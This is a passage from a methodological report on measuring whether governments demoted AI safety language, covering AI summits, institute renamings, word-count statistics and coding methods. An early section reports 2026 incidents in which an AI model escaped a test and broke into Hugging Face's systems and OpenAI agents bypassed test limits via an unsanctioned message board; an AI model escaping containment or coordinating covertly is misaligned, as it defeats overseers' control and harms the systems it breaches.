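# Measuring the demotion of safety language in government AI documents

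## What it means to say that governments demoted AI safety

Many commentators believe that governments have demoted artificial intelligence (AI) safety since early 2025. On their account, ministers who had spoken of preventing harm from AI turned to growth, investment and adoption. They cite different kinds of evidence, including words missing from a communiqué, a public body's change of name and a bill that never appeared. In a sense broad enough to cover all of these, demotion is a fall in the standing of safety relative to other aims. It can show in words, in framing (whether a text presents AI as a danger or an opportunity), in rank among priorities, or in resources. A government may change one of these without changing the others.

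### From Bletchley Park to the test escapes

Most accounts of the demotion start in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, took part along with the European Union. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests such models. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". Six months later, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU still named safety as a goal, but now alongside innovation and inclusivity, calling the three "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe,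 innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), also published by the UK government.

The demotion claim rests mostly on events in 2025. In January Britain's Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth and adoption. In February France hosted the third AI summit, called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and Britain and the US both declined to sign the summit statement. Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard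 Lutnick*, 2025).

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time Britain and the US both endorsed the summit's declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) puts the number of endorsing countries and organisations at 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later figure of 91.

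On 22 July, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* that the British government was looking into a breach with no known precedent. An AI model had escaped from a test unaided and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got past their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic and AISI itself also reported incidents.

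In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September that AI could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if capabilities outran the means of control. Narayan also played the incidents down somewhat, saying that all had arisen in testing or development and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. The language was stronger still by 30 November, when Andy Burnham promised in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

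### What "AI safety" covers

In October 2026, the House of Commons Library, which briefs members of Parliament, described AI safety as referring broadly to ways of mitigating potential risks from AI (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). It also gave the British government's interpretation, the "prevention and mitigation of harms", whether accidental or deliberate. That wording goes back to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting. Officials acknowledged there that no definition was universally agreed. Their own broad definition covered physical, psychological or economic harm to individuals, groups, organisations, nations or the whole world.

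Officials chose a much narrower meaning for the summit itself, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums. Delegates would concentrate on misuse, such as a bad actor using AI in a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions people meant it to have. The same document therefore contained both the broad meaning and the narrow one before the first summit opened.

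Definitions of AI safety varied just as widely outside government. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in 2023 that "AI safety" was not an established term and asked for a broad definition that would count both discrimination in sifting job applications and a self-driving car crash as accidental harms. WFD's *The increasing impact of AI* quotes a narrow definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, which describes AI safety as an area of machine learning research into the causes of unintended behaviour. Rough found that there was still disagreement in 2026 about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

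The two meanings can give opposite trends for the same event. In the British renaming, for example, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team working on criminal misuse. An analyst who counts bias as a safety matter would record a loss of safety work at the institute, while one who counts only misuse and loss of control would record a gain. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the select committee that other programmes in the same department were dealing with bias, so even on the broad meaning, a loss at the institute need not be a loss to the government as a whole.

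Legislation advanced a little on the broad meaning but not on the narrow one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and Rough records that the government had not introduced it by October 2026. Parliament had passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used the power.

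### Four claims and what would refute them

"Governments demoted safety" can stand for any of four claims, and a different observation would sink each one.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Governments use the word "safety" less | Its rate (uses per 1,000 words) holds steady or rises across comparable documents |
| Framing | Governments present AI more as an opportunity and less as a danger | Readers who do not know the dates find the same balance in early and late texts |
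| Rank | Safety gives way to growth more often when the two conflict | Governments accept costs to growth for the sake of safety as often as before |
| Resources | Safety gets less money, fewer staff or weaker legal force | Spending after inflation, headcount and legal powers all hold steady or grow |

The claim about words is the easiest to test and also the easiest to overread. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) opens by observing that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI never uses the word "safety", which anyone can check. But a drop in "safety" may reflect substitution, where another word, such as "security", replaces it while some or all of the work stays the same. The claim about the word would then still be true, but it might not follow that governments had demoted the work.

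It also helps to know which document someone counted. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated TechCrunch's observation that the British government's January 2025 plan never used "harm", "safety" or "threat". But in RUSI's *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch found that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published that month, confirmed the importance of the AI Safety Institute, whose name included "safety". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless TechCrunch was describing a different document.

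Judging how a document frames AI requires reading all of it. The Bletchley signatories began with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and mentioned catastrophe several paragraphs later. Narayan's statement of September 2026 is mostly about escaped agents and the response to them, but its second paragraph discusses the growth, scientific breakthroughs and better public services that AI could bring. A reader who coded only that paragraph, or only the first lines of the Bletchley text, would classify the document as optimistic.

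A government shows how it ranks safety when safety conflicts with another aim, such as growth. Listing the two together doesn't show which would give way, and a government can easily call safety its priority without acting on it. In a letter to another committee chair on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". According to the same letter, the government had "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", meaning ministers had not yet picked one. A binding rule that developers resisted would be much better evidence of how the government ranks safety than the statement about priorities.

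When demotion means a cut in resources, money, staff and law can move in different directions. Britain in late 2026 had new money but no statute on frontier models. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, and the Budget added £500 million. The £500 million also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the share that counts as AI safety again depends on the definition. Both figures are announcements, and actual spending may differ. Britain had no binding law on frontier models in 2023 either, so the lack of one in 2026 is an unkept promise rather than a reduction in legal force.

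### A retreat, a new label or a dip

Writing in *Lawfare* in August 2025, Kraus argues that the retreat from AI safety is real and cites a wide range of evidence. Besides the G7 statement and the Paris summit, Kraus cites both institute renamings, an election-integrity pledge by AI companies that lapsed with no successor, a NATO plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months, and the European Commission's withdrawal of its AI liability directive. Kraus assigns most of the blame, but not all, to the Trump administration. France had turned against binding rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, well before Trump's re-election, and Kraus also points to industry lobbying, competition with China and AI's commercial success.

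Kraus's article also includes counter-evidence, such as new US state laws and joint testing by several safety institutes. Kraus calls such cases "increasingly the exception rather than the norm", but gives no rule for deciding which events to count, and this is the weak point in the argument. Most of the examples concern wording and framing, several concern law, and hardly any show whether safety budgets or staff shrank.

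Buckley and Hüsch, writing for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, reached a similar conclusion about Britain alone. They judged that safety and security no longer featured prominently in Labour's plan, but that the plan did not directly abolish any of the country's safety efforts. In terms of the four claims, they saw a fall in rank without a matching cut in resources.

Others saw the renaming as a change of label and thought the work would continue. Kyle said at the time that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's letter to the select committee also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", which is the same concern about loss of control that was raised in 2023. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute was researching that problem (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).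 In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Ministers and the chair of an institute have an interest in claiming continuity, so their word should not settle the matter. Kyle's assurance appeared in the same press release as the decision not to focus on bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a substantive turn towards defence. Kraus points out that CAISI acquired a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The relabelling account fits Britain fairly well if safety is defined narrowly,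 but it fits much less well if safety is defined broadly, or when applied to the US.

An analyst who counts Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement as a retreat from AI safety is choosing between opposite interpretations of that decision. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that the refusal risked undercutting the country's credibility on safe AI. The government said it refused because the statement did too little on national security. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, called the summit a setback for global AI risk management but thought the refusal might show a willingness "to defend the Bletchley legacy".

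The third reading, that the demotion was a dip that later reversed, became possible only in autumn 2026. In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary. Two days later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry, and in November Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI. This is good evidence of a reversal in British words and framing, backed by some funding, but not about other governments. The escaped agents also can't fully explain the reversal, because by then Britain had a different prime minister from the one who launched the 2025 plan, and an AI minister newly attending Cabinet.

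### Why the dates decide the answer

Starting the comparison in November 2023 makes it easier to find a decline. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British policy further back and finds a light touch for most of that period. By 2021 ministers were calling their approach "pro-innovation", and in a July 2022 policy paper the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Britain gained a state institute for testing advanced AI between July 2022 and February 2025, whereas a comparison that starts in November 2023 shows the word "safety" being dropped from the institute's name.

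Kraus finds a similar pattern in the G7, from enthusiasm after 2016 to caution in 2023 and 2024 and then a focus on prosperity in 2025, and calls it "a full circle". On that view, 2025 looks as much like a return to normal as a retreat. But the return was not quite complete, because the G7 leaders committed in 2018 to encouraging industry to address safety, security, bias and misuse, and the 2025 leaders' text has no equivalent passage.

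The end date matters as much, and in Britain a few weeks can change the result. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 July 2026 a minister answering a question in the House of Lords about AI legislation led with science, productivity and living standards and promoted a "regulation for growth Bill". The OpenAI incident became news within the week, and Narayan's statement to Parliament followed on 7 September. A study of ministers' language that ended in mid-July could miss the change that followed, which a study running to December would have to account for. Safety language could fall from November 2023 to July 2026 and then rise from July to November 2026, so a claim of demotion cannot be checked unless it gives dates.

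## How to count words and code meaning in policy documents

The choice of documents and terms, like the choice of dates, can determine the result of a word count. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the numbers can usually find a decline, or avoid finding one. The safest order is to state the hypothesis, fix the documents and the terms, and only then clean the text, count the terms, adjust for length and test the difference. The last and slowest step is to read the matches in context and check the result against human judgement.

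### Choices to make before counting

A testable hypothesis names a government, a type of document, two periods and a measure. "Governments stopped talking about safety" is too vague to test, but an analyst could test whether, for example, British national AI strategies used safety terms at a lower rate in 2025 than in 2021. That hypothesis is only about words, one of the four claims that "demotion" can cover. The analyst should record in advance, in a dated file, how large a fall would matter and what result would count against the hypothesis.

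The rule for choosing the set of documents, or corpus, should be clear enough that someone else could apply it and get the same set. It should hold the type of document constant, because a communiqué from a safety summit will contain more safety words than an investment plan, whatever the government's priorities are. It also has to specify how to treat forewords, annexes, footnotes and documents that are only partly about AI.

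For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They left out footnotes, references and acknowledgements. The website's topic labels were a poor guide to content. Of the 52 research articles labelled "Ethics & Safety", only seven used any form of "ethics" in the body. OpenAI had also changed some labels after publication. Governments revise their websites too, so an analyst should save a dated copy of every document and should not rely on a site's labels to select the corpus.

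The dictionary is the list of words and phrases to be counted. Wilfley and colleagues grouped variants under 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" all added to one total. Grouping makes the count less sensitive to grammar, but the count then depends heavily on what goes into each group. A narrow safety dictionary might hold only "AI safety" and "loss of control", while a broad one might add "harm", "risk", "bias" and "trustworthy". It is sensible to build the list from documents outside the corpus and to publish results for both a narrow and a broad list.

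### Cleaning, counting and adjusting for length

Government documents often come as PDFs, and extracting the text introduces errors into word counts. A running header that reads "AI Safety Summit" on each of 40 pages adds 40 irrelevant hits for "safety". A word split across two lines may not be counted. Wilfley and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and digits, and reduced words to their base forms, so "risks" and "risk" counted as the same word.

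They also removed stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". This doesn't change the count of "safety", but it reduces the total number of words. An analyst who removes stop words from only one of two documents can no longer compare them.

The next step is to divide by length. If O is the number of hits and N the number of words, the rate per 1,000 words is:

rate = 1,000 × O / N

Raw counts can mislead badly. In Wilfley and colleagues' yearly figures, "safe" and its variants fall from 687 in 2024 to 322 in 2025, but the 2025 collection stopped in July. The monthly count fell by a fifth, from about 57 to about 46, and even that might only mean that OpenAI published fewer or shorter articles.

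Raw word counts can also mislead in studies of politicians. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. By raw counts, the most "Republican" words were "the", "of" and "and", because Republicans had talked more.

### Testing the difference

A rate on its own does not show whether a change is larger than chance would produce, as a teaching page from Lancaster University warns. Take an invented example. A government's first AI strategy has 20 safety hits in 10,000 words, and its second has 9 in 9,000. The rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 words, so it has halved. The usual test is the log-likelihood statistic, G²:

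G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

Here O is the observed number of hits in each document, E is the number to expect if both documents had the same underlying rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over the documents. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a free tool from a language research centre at Lancaster, finds E by sharing out the combined hits in proportion to length. The two strategies have 29 hits in 19,000 words between them, so:

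- E for the first strategy = 10,000 × 29 / 19,000 = 15.26
- E for the second strategy = 9,000 × 29 / 19,000 = 13.74
- G² = 2 × [20 ln(20/15.26) + 9 ln(9/13.74)] = 2 × (5.41 − 3.81) = 3.20

To be significant at the 5% level, G² has to reach 3.84. At the 1% level it has to reach 6.63. So the rate has halved, and yet the test does not rule out chance. (A fuller version of the formula also includes all the words that are not hits, which changes the answer here by less than 0.01.)

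One misclassified word can change whether a study reports a significant decline in safety language. With 8 hits in the second strategy instead of 9, G² would be 4.13 and the fall would count as significant. G² also depends on document length, and would be 6.40 if both documents were twice as long with the original rates. This sensitivity is a good reason to publish the counts as well as the result of the significance test.

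G² also doesn't measure the size of a change. CASS's introduction *Log Ratio* notes that ranking words by log-likelihood puts those with the most evidence of a difference at the top, "even if the actual difference is quite small". The Log Ratio measures size separately, as the base-2 logarithm of one rate divided by the other. If a word's rate halves, the Log Ratio is −1, whatever the length of the documents. The software guide *Compare Corpora* notes that rare words can show a large proportional difference and still miss significance. This can affect counts of "safety", which is fairly rare in most government strategies.

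### Finding the words that changed most

G² suits a term that the analyst chose in advance, but an analyst may also want to find out which words changed most. Monroe and colleagues tried several simple rankings on the abortion speeches and found that each failed. Subtracting one party's proportions from the other's put common words such as "to" and "the" near the top. Odds ratios favoured obscure words. For example, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby".

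Their remedy, weighted log-odds, takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. For a word with y₁ hits in a first text of n₁ words and y₂ hits in a second text of n₂ words, the difference in log-odds is:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

The letters a and A stand for prior information. They act like extra text added to both sides, A words long with a hits in it. The next step is to divide δ by its standard error:

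variance ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = δ / √variance

By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. With no prior, the invented strategies give δ = 0.69 and z = 1.73, so the fall is not quite significant, which matches the G² result. If other government writing on AI contains 1.5 hits per 1,000 words, and the analyst gives this background the weight of 10,000 words, then a = 15 and A = 10,000, and δ shrinks to 0.33 and z to 1.23. The prior pulls the estimates for both documents towards ordinary usage, so only a difference that is large or backed by plenty of data will stand out.

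Ranking words by z gave a much more sensible list, in which Republicans talked about babies and the details of a procedure, and Democrats about women and the right to choose. Monroe and colleagues warn against deleting stop words to tidy such a list, because "her" is on many lists of stop words and obviously matters in a debate about abortion. The method is attractive for AI policy because it can show which words became more common as "safety" declined. With a dictionary of only safety terms, a researcher would miss a government's shift to writing about "security" or "adoption" instead.

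### Why words in one text are not independent draws

Both tests treat every word as a separate random draw. *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) argues that this assumption is always false for language, so an analyst with enough text can almost always find a statistically significant difference, whether or not it means anything.

Words cluster within documents. Once a drafter has used "safety", it is much more likely to appear again in the same document. *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests* (Bestgen, 2017) gives the standard example of "thalidomide", which an earlier study had found to be one of the most typical words of British English, even though all 55 uses came from a single text. The corpus builders had sampled texts, not words, so the text is the proper unit for the test.

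To measure how much this matters, Bestgen took two collections of a million words each, one British and one American, and used several tests to find words that were more common in one variety. He then checked the results against two much larger collections. At a very strict threshold, G² picked out 805 words, and the larger collections confirmed the direction of the difference for 81% of them. A rank test that used each word's rate in each text picked out only 122, of which about 99% were confirmed. The rank test gave fewer false alarms but missed many real differences, finding about 121 confirmed words compared with 654 for G².

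To run a permutation test on government documents, the analyst calculates the rate in each document and the gap between the early and late averages, then shuffles the labels "early" and "late" among the documents many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The invented example has only one document on each side, so the test is uninformative. With three early and three late documents, there are 20 ways to assign the labels and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so even the complete disappearance of the word "safety" could not be significant at the 5% level. With four on each side, the minimum falls to about 0.03.

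This is a problem for the study of AI policy, where a government may have published only two or three strategies in a decade. An analyst can instead use speeches or parliamentary answers, which exist in large numbers, or drop the test and describe the documents one by one. Treating each chapter of a strategy as a separate document doesn't solve the problem, because the same officials wrote all the chapters under the same instructions.

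### When the corpus is every document there is

Analysts use significance tests to draw conclusions about a population from a sample. An analyst who has all four AI summit declarations has the whole population, so if the rate of "safety" halved between two of them, the analyst doesn't need a test to establish that it did.

Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, goes further and argues that researchers who study collections of texts should give up significance tests altogether, since the assumptions needed to generalise from a collection to a language do not hold. A defender of the tests could reply that they still estimate how often a gap this large would appear if the drafters' habits had not changed and only the wording varied by chance. That estimate has some use as a guard against reading too much into small numbers. However, it depends on an imaginary population, and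 the usual formulas falsely assume that words are independent.

For a handful of government documents, Koplenig's advice against significance tests seems mostly right. Readers learn more from "20 hits, then 9" than from "p > 0.05". Tests make sense with a real sample, for example when an analyst draws 500 ministerial speeches at random from 20,000 to describe all 20,000.

### Reading the hits

Someone also has to check what the computer counted. In the OpenAI study, the article with the most uses of "ethics" was an announcement that the company had appointed a chief compliance officer. The word appeared only because it was in the title of his previous job at Uber.

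Searching for word beginnings produces many false matches. "Safe*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, matches "safety" but also "safeguards", which may not be about AI, and "safeguarding", which in British official usage generally means protecting children and vulnerable adults. Whole words can produce false matches too. "Online safety" is mostly about harmful content on internet platforms, and a count of "security" will include food security and social security. The analyst can exclude such phrases or count them separately. The analyst should also count names of institutions separately, since a document can mention the AI Safety Institute many times without arguing for safety.

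These errors can change a result. If 5 of the 20 hits in the first invented strategy turned out to be "online safety", the fall would be from 1.5 to 1.0 per 1,000 words and G² would drop from 3.20 to 0.95. An analyst can read all 29 hits in an hour. With thousands, reading a random sample is reasonable, but each period should be sampled separately, because a false hit that is common in 2023 may be rare in 2026.

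Relevant passages that a dictionary misses are harder to find than false hits. A paragraph about a model escaping from a test, for example, may never use the word "safety". A dictionary written in 2023 probably contains the phrases used at Bletchley Park but lacks those that came in with the incidents of 2026, so its count of safety language would fall even if ministers worried just as much. Researchers can catch these misses by reading some passages that had no hits, again from each period.

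A word's meaning can also change over time. "AI safety" has a different focus in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 than it had at Bletchley, so a steady rate of use between 2023 and 2026 could hide a change of subject. French commonly uses "sécurité" for both safety and security, so a word count of the French versions of Canadian documents would miss a switch from one to the other.

Even a passage correctly counted as mentioning safety may argue against it. Vance's call in Paris to put growth before safety would count as a mention, and a speech attacking the whole idea of safety could have a very high rate of mentions. To tell support from criticism, the analyst has to code what passages mean.

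### Coding passages by meaning

Coding starts with a codebook, a written list of categories with a definition, examples and borderline cases for each. To study framing, a coder might label each paragraph "AI as a danger to manage", "AI as an opportunity", "both" or "neither". To study rank, a coder could record whether safety and growth conflict in a passage and, if so, which takes priority. Two people then code the same passages without consulting each other. If possible, they should not know the documents' dates, because expecting a decline may bias their coding.

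The coders' rate of agreement is not enough by itself, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is at the level of chance. Krippendorff usually advises relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

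Suppose two coders label 100 paragraphs as "danger" or "not danger". They agree on "danger" for 20 paragraphs and on "not danger" for 70, and they disagree about 10, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 50 are "danger" and 150 are "not danger". The chance that two labels drawn at random from that pool differ is 2 × 50 × 150 / (200 × 199), or 0.377. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.377, about 0.73.

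Now suppose that danger is rare. The coders agree on "danger" for only 2 paragraphs and on "not danger" for 88, and again disagree about 10. They still agree 90% of the time, but alpha is only 0.24. Of the 12 paragraphs that at least one coder marked "danger", they agree on only 2. A study of safety language in growth plans is likely to resemble this second case, so a report of "90% agreement" is not good evidence that its coding is reliable.

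When alpha is low, the coders discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and try again on fresh passages. A high alpha shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules capture what the analyst wanted to measure. For example, if both coders treat every mention of regulation as a mention of danger, they will agree closely but measure the wrong thing.

### Using a language model as a coder

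Human coding is slow, and researchers increasingly give the work to large language models. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, describes one such procedure and applies it to debates on AI in the European Parliament. The model first summarises each sentence and proposes frames, such as "AI Benefits", "AI Risks" and "AI Impact on Work". Researchers merge, discard or redefine the frames, and the model then sorts the text into the final categories.

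Kubli argues for this approach on the grounds that older statistical methods group words that occur together, which often identifies subjects rather than frames. A paragraph that praises AI in hospitals and one that warns against it may share most of their vocabulary. But when the model proposes the categories in a study of change, they may fit the period that supplies the most text. Human coders can guard against this by using equal samples from each period to finalize the codebook.

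The standard way to check a model's labels is to compare them with human labels. Precision is the share of passages the model marks that humans also mark. Recall is the share of passages humans mark that the model also marks. Both scores need to be good, but even then the labels can show a false trend.

Suppose that a model codes 1,000 early passages and 1,000 late ones, and that humans code a random 200 from each period.

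| Invented example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all passages the model marks as "danger" | 30% | 20% |
| Marked by the model, in the sample of 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Marked by humans, in the sample of 200 | 62 | 52 |
| Marked by both | 55 | 36 |
| Precision | 92% | 90% |
| Recall | 89% | 69% |
| Corrected share | 31% | 26% |

Across both periods, the model's precision is 91% and its recall is 80%, which many researchers would accept. But the model misses a much larger share of the passages from the later period, perhaps because ministers began describing danger in new terms. By the model's labels, talk of danger fell by ten percentage points, but half of that fall is measurement error.

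The corrected shares use a simple form of a method that Naoki Egami and colleagues published in 2023 under the name design-based supervised learning. The analyst takes the model's share for the whole set and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the hand-coded sample:

corrected share = model's share + average of (human label − model label)

For the late period, the difference is (52 − 40) / 200, or 6 points, which raises 20% to 26%. If some passages were more likely to be selected than others, each difference is weighted by one divided by its passage's chance of selection. The method works even when the model is biased, as long as the analyst chose the hand-coded passages at random with known probabilities and the human labels are right. It also gives a valid margin of error. In this example, the margin on the corrected fall is about five points either way, so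 the true fall could be between about zero and ten points. To narrow the margin, humans would have to code more passages.

Analysts should also use the same model version for both periods. Open models such as the one Kubli used make this easier, since researchers can keep a copy. Hiding the dates works less well on a model than on a person, because the Bletchley Declaration and much of the commentary on it are probably in the model's training data.

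### A 2026 instrument for scoring governance proposals

In July 2026, Carvão, Adler and colleagues published *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, which presents a more elaborate tool designed to score AI policies on five themes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. Their instrument shows how hard it is to satisfy a principle they take from a 2013 article by the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart, who argued that automated methods should assist human judgement, not replace it, and that each new use needs its own extensive validation.

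The team interviewed 24 experts and assembled 91 model policies, nearly all American. It broke the five themes into 31 weighted items. Within safety and security, for example, requirements for testing count for 25% and protections for whistleblowers for 10%. A computer then splits each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. It turns each passage and each item's definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The closer a passage's list is to an item's list, the higher the passage scores on that item. The policy's score for each item is the score of its best-matching passage.

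Under that last rule, a single strong passage can raise a whole document's score, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge. Longer documents also have more chances at a high score, which would not be true of a rate per 1,000 words. The scale has no real zero, since the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law of 1890, scores 36.5 out of 100 for AI safety and security.

The scores measure whether a topic is present, not what a policy does about it. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument does not distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting. An order that abolished safety testing could therefore score as high as the law that had required it. This is a serious limitation for a study of demotion. Grouping safety and security under one heading is another, because a government could replace one with the other without changing the score much.

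To validate the method, the team checked whether each of the 91 policies scored highest on the theme experts had assigned it. They report that 73 did, just over 80%, but the scores in their table give 69. The failures are concentrated among the safety and security policies, which matter most here. Only 9 of those 20 scored highest on their own theme, and as a group they scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues think the overlap is a real feature of AI policy, and cybersecurity does belong to both themes. But the method is poorly suited to measuring whether safety has lost ground, because it scores most safety policies highest on another theme.

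The team had also used the 91 policies to help develop the scoring items, so it ran a second test on 883 other American public documents. The instrument and two commercial language models assigned broadly similar proportions of these documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. They differed mainly in how they separated safety from national security. The three methods could produce similar proportions without putting the same documents in each category. The team also checked some results by hand against an existing set of topic tags, but it reports no precision, recall or Krippendorff's alpha.

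Carvão and colleagues also gave six commercial models the same prompt and scoring items. For California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, the safety and security scores ranged from 50 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 78.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. An analyst who scored older documents with one of these models and newer documents with the other could find a difference of almost 29 points even if the wording had not changed.

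## The words of the AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments issued a joint declaration at each of the four AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026. The four texts suit a word count because they are the same type of document and a person can read them all in half an hour. They also make up the whole series, so the count needs no significance test.

The counts below cover only the body of each declaration, not titles, headings, footnotes or lists of signatories. A hyphenated term such as "risk-based" counts as one word and as a hit for "risk", but "cybersecurity" does not count as a hit for "security".

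| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 10.6 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 0 |
| "Safety" outside proper names | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 9.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 0 |
| "Risk" and its compounds | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 15.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
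| "Safe" | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "Secure" or "security" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Adopt" and its forms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The number of times "safety" appears falls at each summit after Bletchley, but its rate rises slightly at Seoul, because the Seoul Declaration uses the word 8 times to Bletchley's 12 and is only 60% as long. The rate then falls by more than half at Paris and reaches zero at New Delhi.

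Proper names account for the rise at Seoul. Three of the eight hits in the UK government's copy are in the names of the AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (a set of voluntary promises by companies) and the declaration's annex. Bletchley has one such hit, a reference to future "AI Safety Summits". Without names, the rate falls from 9.7 at Bletchley to 7.3 at Seoul. The Seoul text also mentions "AI safety institutes" in lower case, which could be a name or a description. Excluding it too would reduce the Seoul rate to 5.9.

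"Risk" fell earlier and faster than "safety". Its largest drop came between Bletchley and Seoul, when the rate went from 15.9 to 5.9. The Seoul summit was in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden still led Britain and the US, though commentators usually date the demotion to 2025. The four remaining uses at Seoul are also vaguer. Two are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation, and the other two refer to the risks of AI in general, whereas the Bletchley signatories had named intentional misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

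### Reading the hits

At Bletchley, many uses of "safety" were tied to a task or a duty. Signatories said developers of the most capable systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, mentioned safety testing twice and resolved to support a research network on safety. At Seoul, three of the five uses outside proper names were in the phrase "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity". The other two concerned safety institutes and safety research, so the text kept some practical content.

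After the Paris summit, many observers thought that safety had vanished altogether. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the concept "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". As a claim about the word, that would be false. In the copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safety" appears four times:

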